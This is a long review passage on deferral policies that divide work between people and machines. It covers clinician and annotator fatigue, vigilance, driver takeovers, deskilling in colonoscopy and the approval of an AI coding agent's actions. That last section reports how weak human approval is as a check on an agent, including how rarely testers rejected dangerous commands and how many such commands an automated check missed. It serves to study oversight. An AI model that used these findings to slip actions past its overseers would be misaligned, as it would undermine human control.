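Few studies have tested whether less work improves accuracy. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe one in airport security that compared X-ray screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time with screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes and choose their own breaks. The two groups detected about the same share of simulated threats. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, an older study, compared 21 radiologists and found higher specificity among those who spent less than a quarter of their working hours on mammograms. Those radiologists had no clear advantage in overall accuracy, and the number of mammograms a radiologist read in a year made no difference.

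The effect of an unbroken run of hard cases is even less certain. Backmann and colleagues mention laboratory experiments in which sensitivity fell and specificity rose as people worked through 60 to 100 X-rays or CT scans. In one of these, Krupinski and colleagues tested how well 40 radiologists and trainees could find bone fractures. According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, the participants saw 30 easier X-rays followed by 30 harder ones. A fall in sensitivity could therefore come from the harder images, fatigue or both. An experiment could separate these causes by giving everyone the same final images after either an easy run or a hard one.

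Some types of case involve more work than others. Radiologist Ana Lourenco told The Hospitalist that a screening exam with digital breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, contains hundreds of images, compared with four for an ordinary digital mammogram. She thought this might contribute to fatigue. A deferral policy that halved the number of exams but sent a radiologist mainly the time-consuming ones could leave them with as much work as before.

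### Lapses among online annotators

Many offline evaluations use CIFAR10H, a set of human answers from crowd workers who each labelled 200 photographs in one session. Mou and colleagues compared the accuracy of all 2,571 workers between the first and second halves of their sessions. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the built-in attention checks.

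Chance alone would produce a fall that large in only one or two workers with average accuracy, so most of the 18 lapses were probably real. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so unusually hard images were not the cause. The 18 make up only 0.7% of the workers, too few to have much effect on an estimate that averages over everyone, though such lapses matter more to a system that depends on one person.

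The lapses also varied in form. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to around 15% accuracy for a while and recovered. A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session and then declined. Either fatigue or loss of interest could explain some of these changes. Because everyone labelled 200 photographs, it is also unclear whether a shorter session would have prevented them.

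### FALCON, a policy that counts the cases

Zhang and colleagues built their method, FALCON, around the fatigue curve described earlier, in which accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with the number of deferred cases, n. The formula for the decline is

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − m)))

where m is the number of cases at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor, and k controls how steep the fall is. One of the published curves has a peak of 95%, a floor of 50% and a k of 0.09. In a session of 100 cases, its m is 50.

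| Deferred cases handled so far | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 94% |
| 50 | 72.5% |
| 80 | 53% |

Suppose the machine has a 75% chance of being right on every case. A developer who measured people only on their first 20 cases would estimate human accuracy at about 93%. The developer would then defer all 100 cases to the person and predict a gain of 18 percentage points over the machine alone. But the person would get only about 72 of the 100 cases right, three fewer than the machine. By the 80th case, the person would have a 53% chance of being right, compared with the machine's 75%. The best policy defers 47 cases and leaves the other 53 to the machine, for a total of about 81 correct answers.

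A developer who used records from full sessions would make the opposite mistake. They would see that people average 72% accuracy and the machine 75%, so they would never defer to the person and would miss a gain of about six points.

When cases vary in difficulty, the policy also has to save the person for the cases where they are most useful. Deferring a scan on which a radiologist is slightly better than the software may tire her before one on which she is much better. FALCON therefore treats the session as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard mathematical framework for choosing a series of actions when each action affects the next situation and the total has to stay within limits. At each step:

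1. The policy receives the current image and the number of cases it has deferred so far.
2. It gives the case to the machine or the person. Only a deferral adds to the count.
3. It earns one point if the resulting decision is correct.

The training objective is to maximize points over the session while keeping the share of deferred cases within a set range. For a target coverage of about 40%, for example, Zhang and colleagues set a deferral range of 55% to 65%. If the policy defers too much or too little, the training procedure increases the penalty until the share is back within the range. Every training session uses a simulated person with a different fatigue curve, so that the policy can handle new people.

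Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four existing deferral methods on images of everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and scenes that evoke emotions. They scored each method by the area under its accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly its average accuracy across all levels of coverage. FALCON beat the best alternative by 3.0 points on everyday objects and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three image types.

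FALCON's advantage was larger when people tired more. On everyday objects, with each method trained for the specific fatigue pattern, it led by 0.8 points when the simulated people stayed accurate, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue. Dividing the work between person and machine beat giving it all to either one only when people tired. Much of the gain from dividing the work in this simulation therefore came from relieving the person. An offline evaluation that used people's average accuracy over full sessions would miss that benefit.

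The size of the benefit depends on the assumed fatigue curve, because every person in these tests was simulated. In the simulation, every deferred case is equally tiring, the person is equally likely to err on easy and difficult images, and nobody recovers until the next session. Zhang and colleagues also tried a curve from a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did better than the other methods, but this test applied a fatigue curve from mammography to a simulated person classifying colon tissue.

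The tests also don't show whether real people respond to the number of cases as FALCON assumes. Someone who receives 30 deferred cases over a whole morning may not perform like someone who has just read 30 in a row. The rest between cases might help, or the waiting might make it harder to concentrate. And if accuracy improves over a session, as it did in English screening, a policy that limits a radiologist's workload to keep her fresh would guard against a decline in accuracy that doesn't happen.

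### EDA-L2D, a policy that follows the person's record

Mou and colleagues' method, EDA-L2D, does not assume a particular fatigue curve. Its main version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next. With each new image, the network also receives a record of whether the person was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome. If the machine handled the previous case, the record stays the same. A simpler version does not use this record and learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session.

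These methods beat a standard policy by the 0.9 to 3.5 points mentioned earlier when tested on simulated people whose accuracy followed the three annotators' curves. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, the main version gained 3.8 points for the first annotator and 1.8 for the second. Its gain of 0.8 points for the third was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers.

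The replay used the same 200 answers from which Mou and colleagues had calculated each annotator's accuracy curve, so the policy already had information about when each lapse occurred. The result shows that the gain does not depend on simulated answers, but it does not show that the method could predict a lapse in a new session.

Most of the benefit came from knowing the person's usual pattern over the session. When Mou and colleagues withheld all information about recent answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Recent answers were more useful when the person departed from that pattern, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points when the person's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points.

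The learned pattern could also be misleading. Mou and colleagues tested sessions ten steps longer than those used in training. When the third annotator's accuracy in the extra steps was ten points lower than at the end of the original session, the main version did 1.6 points worse than the standard policy. The simpler version still did slightly better than the standard policy.

For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the fatigue pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. That study measured how closely each trainee's report matched the final version, which is only an indirect measure of accuracy. When Mou and colleagues rescaled the pattern to a realistic range of accuracy for radiologists, the changes over the week were too small to affect which cases the policy should defer, so they exaggerated them. With the exaggerated changes, EDA-L2D raised the area under the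 ROC curve from 0.79 to 0.84 for one group of simulated radiologists and from 0.77 to 0.81 for another. The need to exaggerate suggests that ordinary fatigue may often be too weak for such a policy to use.

On tweets, the main version gained about 1.3 points with simulated moderators who tired and 0.9 points with one who improved through practice. The second result matters because a policy designed only for fatigue would send too few cases to a moderator who was improving.

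Neither Mou and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on people at work. Their simulations show that tracking human accuracy can improve a policy if accuracy changes as they assume. The simulations don't show how much real people's accuracy depends on the number of cases they receive, or how people would react to a system that sends them less work after a run of mistakes.

### Learning only from the cases that people receive

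A policy that follows a person's record can keep underestimating their accuracy after a temporary lapse. Suppose a moderator makes several mistakes while distracted, and the policy stops sending her posts. She may be back to normal ten minutes later, but the policy gets no new answers from her that would show it. An estimate that is too low can therefore last indefinitely, whereas one that is too high leads to more deferrals, which provide the data to correct it. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check the person's current accuracy.

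*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* includes such checks for a changing group of experts. For each case, the algorithm usually takes the action that currently looks best, but sometimes picks at random among the possible answers and the available experts. It then learns only whether that action was right. In one test on 100,000 news articles, each of three simulated experts reliably recognised two of four topics and guessed on the rest. Each expert's known topics and availability changed over time.

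The paper proves an upper limit on regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Under certain technical conditions, expected regret over T cases grows no faster than T to the power of 2/3. If the number of cases grows a thousandfold, the limit on total regret grows a hundredfold, so the limit per case falls to a tenth of what it was.

The proof assumes that changes in the experts' accuracy and availability do not depend on what the algorithm does. Under this assumption, an expert can become less accurate in the afternoon, but not because the algorithm sent her 50 articles that morning. The guarantee therefore does not cover fatigue that the algorithm causes.

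### When waiting is part of the cost

Sending someone too many cases also creates a queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a language model answers questions and can pass them to a group of experts with limited time. One new question arrives each round. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer from the model, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. In the main experiments, the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round, and the queue holds at most eight questions.

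The best rule is to defer when the expected cost of the model's error is greater than the cost of review plus the extra waiting. If h is the model's chance of being right, that means

1 − h > 0.25 + cost of extra waiting

The last question of the period is the simplest example because there are no later arrivals to consider. If the queue is empty, a deferred question would wait about two rounds on average, for a delay penalty of 0.06, so the system should defer it if the model's chance of being right is below 69%. If four questions are already in the queue, the wait would be about 13 rounds and the penalty 0.40, which lowers the cutoff to 35%. With seven in the queue, the cutoff is about 9%. The system should therefore defer a question that the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly when the queue is empty, but not when four questions are already waiting.

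The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, but it gets feedback only on answers that an expert reviews. If early results make a certain type of answer look more reliable than it is, the system stops deferring those answers and gets no further reviews that could correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews. In tests on medical exam questions, the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. A policy that used that confidence as its estimate of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the algorithm.

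The experts in this model are always right, however long the queue. That assumption is least plausible at busy times, when the rule sends them only the questions that the language model is most likely to get wrong. If four questions were waiting and the experts' accuracy had dropped to 90%, the cutoff for deferral should fall from 35% to 25%, and a system that still assumed perfect experts would defer too often. If the experts instead responded to the queue by working twice as fast without making more mistakes, waits would be shorter and the cutoff should rise to about 57%, so a system that kept the 35% cutoff would defer too rarely.

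## How long periods of automation affect attention and taking over control

When a deferral policy leaves nearly everything to the machine, the person has little to do for long stretches. They may have to watch the machine in case it fails, or they may do other work until it hands them a step. In both cases, they have to act well at short notice. If their accuracy was recorded during continuous work, they may do worse after a long wait than those records suggest, or better if the machine has done the tiring parts.

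### Watching for rare events

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth reproduced the monotony of the job in a laboratory. Observers watched a pointer move in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report its rare double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that most later studies of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, found a similar curve.

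Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance from the more intense attention that some tasks need. Driving down a long, straight, empty highway takes vigilance, while driving through a city at rush hour takes constant active processing. A policy that automates most of a job can turn work that needs active processing into work that needs vigilance.

Observers might miss more signals because they become worse at telling a double jump from a single one (a lower d′) or because they want stronger evidence before they report one (a higher threshold). Suppose an observer starts with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1.5, which gives a miss rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. If d′ falls to 1.5, the miss rate rises to 50% and the false-alarm rate stays at 7%. If the threshold rises to 2 instead, the miss rate also rises to 50%, but the false-alarm rate falls to 2%.

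An experiment that counts only detected signals can't show whether people miss more of them because of a higher threshold for reporting a signal, lower sensitivity or more lapses of attention. Hemmerich and colleagues criticize much of the research for relying on such measures. One study that separated these explanations found evidence for all three, but later studies with the same method found clear evidence only for the higher threshold and the lapses. If that holds up, feedback or a clearer sense of the consequences of a miss may reduce part of the decrement.

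Researchers disagree about the cause. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can replenish it. In support, *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites experiments in which accuracy fell more over time when the task also required spatial working memory. Underload theories hold that watching is so undemanding that people respond automatically and their minds wander. Early underload theories were based on low arousal, which, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, could not explain why people find these tasks effortful, tiring and stressful. Later versions based on mind-wandering are less open to that objection.

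The dispute matters for deferral because the theories imply different policies. If watching depletes attention, people should watch for shorter periods, but if it leaves them understimulated, it might be better to send them some extra cases that the machine could have decided. Noyes, in a history of vigilance research, lists shorter watches, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines among the remedies that Mackworth found helpful. These don't settle the dispute, because a break could restore a depleted resource but could equally relieve boredom.

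The decrement is also far from universal in real work. The English mammogram readers described earlier found about the same share of cancers throughout a session of 200 cases. They had a decision to make every minute or so and could stop when they liked, whereas Mackworth's observers mostly had nothing to report. A radiologist who reads a steady queue of deferred scans resembles the English readers. If she instead watches software read the scans and steps in when it errs, she is more like Mackworth's observers, and her old readings are a worse guide to her accuracy.

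### Watching a machine while doing other work

Most people who oversee a machine also have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this in two experiments with a simple flight simulator, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people each flew four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

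Parasuraman and colleagues had participants monitor an automated system for failures. For some, the system's reliability stayed either high or low, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than those whose system varied, which the researchers called complacency. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference.

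Monotony alone doesn't easily explain that last result, because the people who only monitored should have been the most bored, yet they did best. The sessions were much shorter than Mackworth's two-hour watches, which may be part of the reason. But the result suggests that people with competing tasks shifted attention from a predictable system to the tasks they had to do by hand. When the system's reliability varied, they seem to have kept some of that attention on it.

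A developer could easily get the wrong figure for human accuracy from a trial that differs from deployment in these respects. Staff who only check the software during a trial may catch most of its failures, then catch fewer once they also have to answer telephones. A pilot phase in which engineers keep adjusting the software could have a similar effect, because uneven performance keeps people alert until the software becomes stable. The figure could instead be too low if the records came from years of work beside a stable system and the new policy made the machine's involvement less predictable, since people might then catch more failures than before.

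### Losing track of the situation

Someone who takes over a task also needs situation awareness, which is a grasp of the task's current state, what that state means and what is likely to happen next. People who do a task themselves acquire much of this as they go. For example, a user who merges customer accounts by hand will remember which duplicates looked doubtful, but will have to find this out if an agent does the merging.

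Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules, and then making the program fail. People who had lost situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance and changes in feedback, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from active to passive processing. On this account, people remember and understand less when they have no decision to make, even if they are looking at the same screen.

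Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined this experiment with 17 others in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the work or takes over later stages of it, which run from gathering information to carrying out the action. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is +1 if results always improve with more automation and −1 if they always get worse.

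| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help until the automation failed, and then made things worse. The correlations measure how consistent the direction of the effect is, but not its size. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance.

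The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing a machine that only supplied or analysed information with one that also chose the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, though only two of the six experiments seem to have contributed to the second figure.

Performance after a breakdown matters most for deferral, because the uncertain part of an offline estimate is how well the person does on the steps the machine hands over. The meta-analysis suggests that such performance tends to get worse as people do less of the work. But the breakdowns it covered were sudden, and a deferral normally comes with a signal that the person is now in charge. A timely signal might prevent some of the loss.

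Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 studies reasonably, but argue that large technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from laboratory results. They would rather develop design principles by observing complex settings. The sample gives them some support, since all but four of the experiments used students and only three used experts.

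### Handing control back to a driver

Driving is a useful test of these ideas because the driver has to take over in the middle of a continuous task, while the car keeps moving. Researchers usually look at takeover time, from the request to take control until the driver brakes or steers, and takeover quality, meaning how well the driver performs afterwards. At 120 kilometres an hour, the car travels another 33 metres for each extra second of delay. But a fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one, because a driver can grab the wheel at once and still not know that there is a lorry in the next lane.

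The type of automation largely determines what the driver is doing when a takeover request comes. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead, but the driver still has to attend to the road. A highly automated car lets the driver look away and do something else. Drivers who take up another task have lower situation awareness than in manual driving, and when the request comes they have to turn away from that task before they can start to assess the traffic.

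Boredom may draw drivers' attention away from the road. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* links the vigilance decrement to a state in which drivers are vulnerable to both distraction and drowsiness. In that state, they are likely to stop monitoring the road and turn to something unrelated. The length of an automated stretch could therefore affect a takeover in two ways, by dulling the attention of drivers who keep watching and by leading others to stop watching. If a switching policy hands over control after ten minutes, the driver may be in a different state than after an hour.

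The effects of partial automation, where the driver must keep supervising, are less settled. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. A developer can't safely assume that every automated stretch leaves drivers inattentive, or that telling them to keep watching will keep them attentive.

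### What a switching policy learns from a driver's records

The simulated car built by Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues shows how the effects of a handover can drop out of a switching policy. Their algorithm learns how a human drives by counting. For each state s, it estimates the probability that the human takes action a as

p(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the human has been in control in that state, and N(s, a) is the number of those times when they took that action. The state covers the traffic level, what the car is driving on and what lies ahead in each direction. It leaves out how long the human has been driving. In this model, a driver who took the wheel a second ago behaves exactly like one who has held it for an hour.

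The switching cost is a fixed penalty for each change of control, and it does not affect the model's prediction of what the human will do next.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues simulate human drivers whose perceptual error stays the same after a handover. At each step, the car can move into one of three cells. The driver perceives each cell's penalty with a random error and steers towards the cell where it seems lowest. The penalty is 0 for a clear road, 2 for grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car, and the error has a standard deviation of 2. If the choice is between a clear lane and a lane with a car in it, such a driver would hit the car about once in 5,000 choices. If the error doubled for someone who had just looked up from a phone, the driver would hit the car about once in 26 choices.

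The machine in the simulation had trained only on roads without other cars, so the algorithm learned to let it drive in light traffic and to give control to the human in heavy traffic. This is sensible if the human always performs at their best, but it places handovers where a slow or confused driver can do the most damage.

An invented example shows how the length of the human's turn affects the result. Suppose that in heavy traffic the average cost per step is 1.0 for the machine and 0.6 for a settled driver, but 1.8 for a driver in the first five steps after a handover. Each switch to the driver adds a cost of 2. Records from continuous driving contain only the 0.6, so a policy fitted to them is based on an estimated saving of 0.4 for each step the driver is in control, minus 2 for the switch. This estimate leaves out the slow start, which adds 5 × (1.8 − 0.6) = 6 to the cost.

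| Steps of heavy traffic | Predicted saving from handing over | True saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −4 |
| 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 40 | 14 | 8 |

The policy should leave the machine in charge during short bursts of traffic, but it hands over to the human whenever a burst lasts more than five steps. Deferral is still worthwhile over long stretches, though less so than it appears from the records.

A developer who knew about the slow start could raise the switching cost from 2 to 8, and every prediction in the table would be right. This works only if every handover does the same harm. On an empty road, the five steps a driver needs to settle in may do almost no harm, so the best policy would hand over before the traffic builds up. The saving over ten steps of traffic would then be 2 again, if the early steps of human control added no extra cost. A policy with a fixed switching cost of 8 would not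 make that handover. A fixed switching cost also can't reflect whether the driver has been passive for one minute or fifty.

A more complete solution is to fit p(a | s, k), where k is the number of steps since the human took over. Continuous driving data contains almost no examples of small k, except at the start of each trip, when the car is probably parked or moving slowly. Reweighting can't supply the missing records of a driver who has just taken over in dense traffic. Adding k also requires a lot of data, because distinguishing ten values of it would turn the simulation's roughly 1,900 states into about 19,000.

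Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their algorithm learns while its policies are running, so it would observe real drivers after real handovers. In one experiment, it learned over 20,000 short drives. But it would average the moments after a handover with all the others. In the example above, if 30% of the human's steps in heavy traffic came just after a handover, the average cost would be 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.96. The human would look slightly better than the machine everywhere, even though they are much worse just after a handover and much better later.

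In another of their experiments, ten teams with drivers of different skill shared what the algorithm learned about the road, while each driver had a separate record. A developer could perhaps treat handovers similarly, by estimating the usual slow start from many drivers and each driver's ability once settled from that driver alone. That would need far fewer handovers per person, but it would miss drivers who recover unusually slowly.

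Records of continuous driving can also make a driver look worse than they would be under the new policy. Someone who drives for three hours gets tired, and on an empty motorway their attention may drift for the same reasons that Mackworth's observers missed signals. If the machine drives the empty stretch and returns control well before the junction, the driver could arrive there fresher than they were in the logs. Whether this gain outweighs the slow start after taking over depends on the warning they get and what they did while the machine was driving.

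### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents for programming bring the same problems to office work. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action, so the user had to check a long series of mostly harmless requests.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, and used this research to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check in August 2026.

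An approval rate alone is a poor measure of attention, because it also depends on how many requests deserve rejection. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfectly attentive user who rejects only those will approve 99%. A second user might reject eight of the dangerous commands and 22 harmless ones they don't want, and so approve 97%. A third might reject 30 at random and also approve 97%, but would catch only 0.3 dangerous commands on average. The approval rate is highest for the most attentive user and doesn't distinguish between the other two.

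The contrast with plans is suggestive, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design, but they would rarely have that kind of objection to a request to list the files in a folder.

The 97% covers only the requests that people still received. About half of the active users of the command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users who find the requests pointless can avoid them, so those who still answer them may be more careful than average.

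Measuring attention directly requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a prepared environment. Once in each session, the displayed text of a harmless request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

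This resembles a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If impatient testers approved everything quickly and reached 50 requests sooner, some of the decline would reflect differences between testers. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, which could have made them less careful than ordinary users, although knowing that someone was evaluating them, even without knowing on what, could have had the opposite effect.

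Even so, such a low rejection rate for a clearly dangerous command is strong evidence that approval alone is a weak safeguard. A developer who measured only the early part of a session would estimate that people catch more than three times as many dangerous commands as they do later.

These testers would have added little as a second line of defence. The automated check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and testers rejected only six of those (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands that the check blocked. Applying their overall rejection rate of 13.6% to the 116 would have predicted about 16 catches. The difference between 16 and six comes from case mix, so a developer could find it in the records by matching the testers' decisions with the check's.

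Records from the old default can't show how people behave under the new one. When the automated check blocks a command, the agent often looks for a safer route but sometimes asks the user directly. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users therefore see fewer requests, and a larger share of them involve a real risk. By the reasoning about rare targets, users should become more willing to refuse, and the old records would then understate how many dangers they catch. But people who have come to rely on the check may also assume that any request that reaches them is probably fine.

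### From approving steps to interrupting

Users had already begun to change how they supervised the agent before Anthropic changed the default. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

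Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this interpretation and are evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. They do not show that interrupting catches as many mistakes as approving each action. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad command before it runs, while someone who interrupts has to notice it in time.

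The interruption rate has the same weakness as the approval rate, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to provide context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

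A falling rate of intervention can be equally ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because they were watching less closely, but a better agent would also have needed less intervention.

The agent also hands decisions to the user on its own initiative, which is what deferral means for switching policies. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Asking people to choose may keep them better informed than asking them to confirm, if the experiments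 on automated action selection apply to this kind of work.

How much the user has to catch up on depends on how long the agent has been working. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a user who is asked a question after so short a time probably has little to catch up on. But the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who returns after such a turn has to work out what the agent did before they can answer well, much like a driver who looks up from another task. Their answers from shorter, closely supervised sessions may be a poor guide to how well they will answer after a long turn.

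## How skills decline when a machine does most of the work

Deskilling is a lasting loss of unaided ability through lack of practice. It does not pass as easily as a radiologist's fatigue, which eases after a break, or the brief difficulty a driver has after taking the wheel. It may take months or years to develop, so a short trial of a deferral policy can miss it, as can old records.

Lisanne Bainbridge gave the first well-known account of the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). The concern, as Heydari (2026) summarises it in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, is that people still have to handle exceptional situations but no longer get the practice that would prepare them.

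Deferral could easily cause skills to decline. Suppose a radiologist used to read 10,000 scans a year and the software now handles 8,000. She loses most of her practice at recognising normal tissue, and the 2,000 scans she still reads are mainly the ones that are hard for the software. She often doesn't learn whether she was right, and if the software gives no answer on the scans it defers, she can't compare her reading with its answer either. However, she may learn more from a hard scan than from an easy one, so her accuracy on deferred scans won't necessarily fall.

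### Unaided colonoscopy in Poland

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics were part of a trial in which the AI was on some days and off on others, so doctors still did many examinations without it.

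Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, while doctors got used to the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The rate was 25.3% in the 734 examinations done with AI after the change.

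The study's comparison of the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed between them. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, so part of the change may reflect a few unusually good months followed by ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

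Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to a loss of effort than a loss of ability. Lack of practice is a weak explanation for such a quick fall, because the doctors did only 18% fewer unaided examinations than before and still handled the camera and watched the screen when they used AI.

The detection rate in examinations with AI was also lower than expected. A randomised trial had found that the same product raises detection by about a fifth, which would have taken these clinics from 28% to about 34%, but they reached only 25%. This suggests that either the doctors searched less carefully even with the AI on, or the patients or the pace of work reduced detection in every examination.

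In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may be reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably spots growths, they might focus less on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

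If the fall is real, a short trial run after the machine has arrived could be misleading. Within the later period, the AI seems to raise detection by 2.9 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, but detection with the AI is still 3.1 points lower than in the earlier period. Neither difference is statistically significant. A hospital that compared days with deferral to days without it, using the same radiologists, could be misled in the same way.

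### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger.

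| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a smaller drop than in the Polish study remains possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to depend on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over more than a year could have hidden a loss of skill in that group.

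Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The harm may therefore disappear once people stop using AI. That would be reassuring about lasting skill but less so about deferral, because a deferral system stays in place, so the people working with it are in a situation more like that of the Polish doctors.

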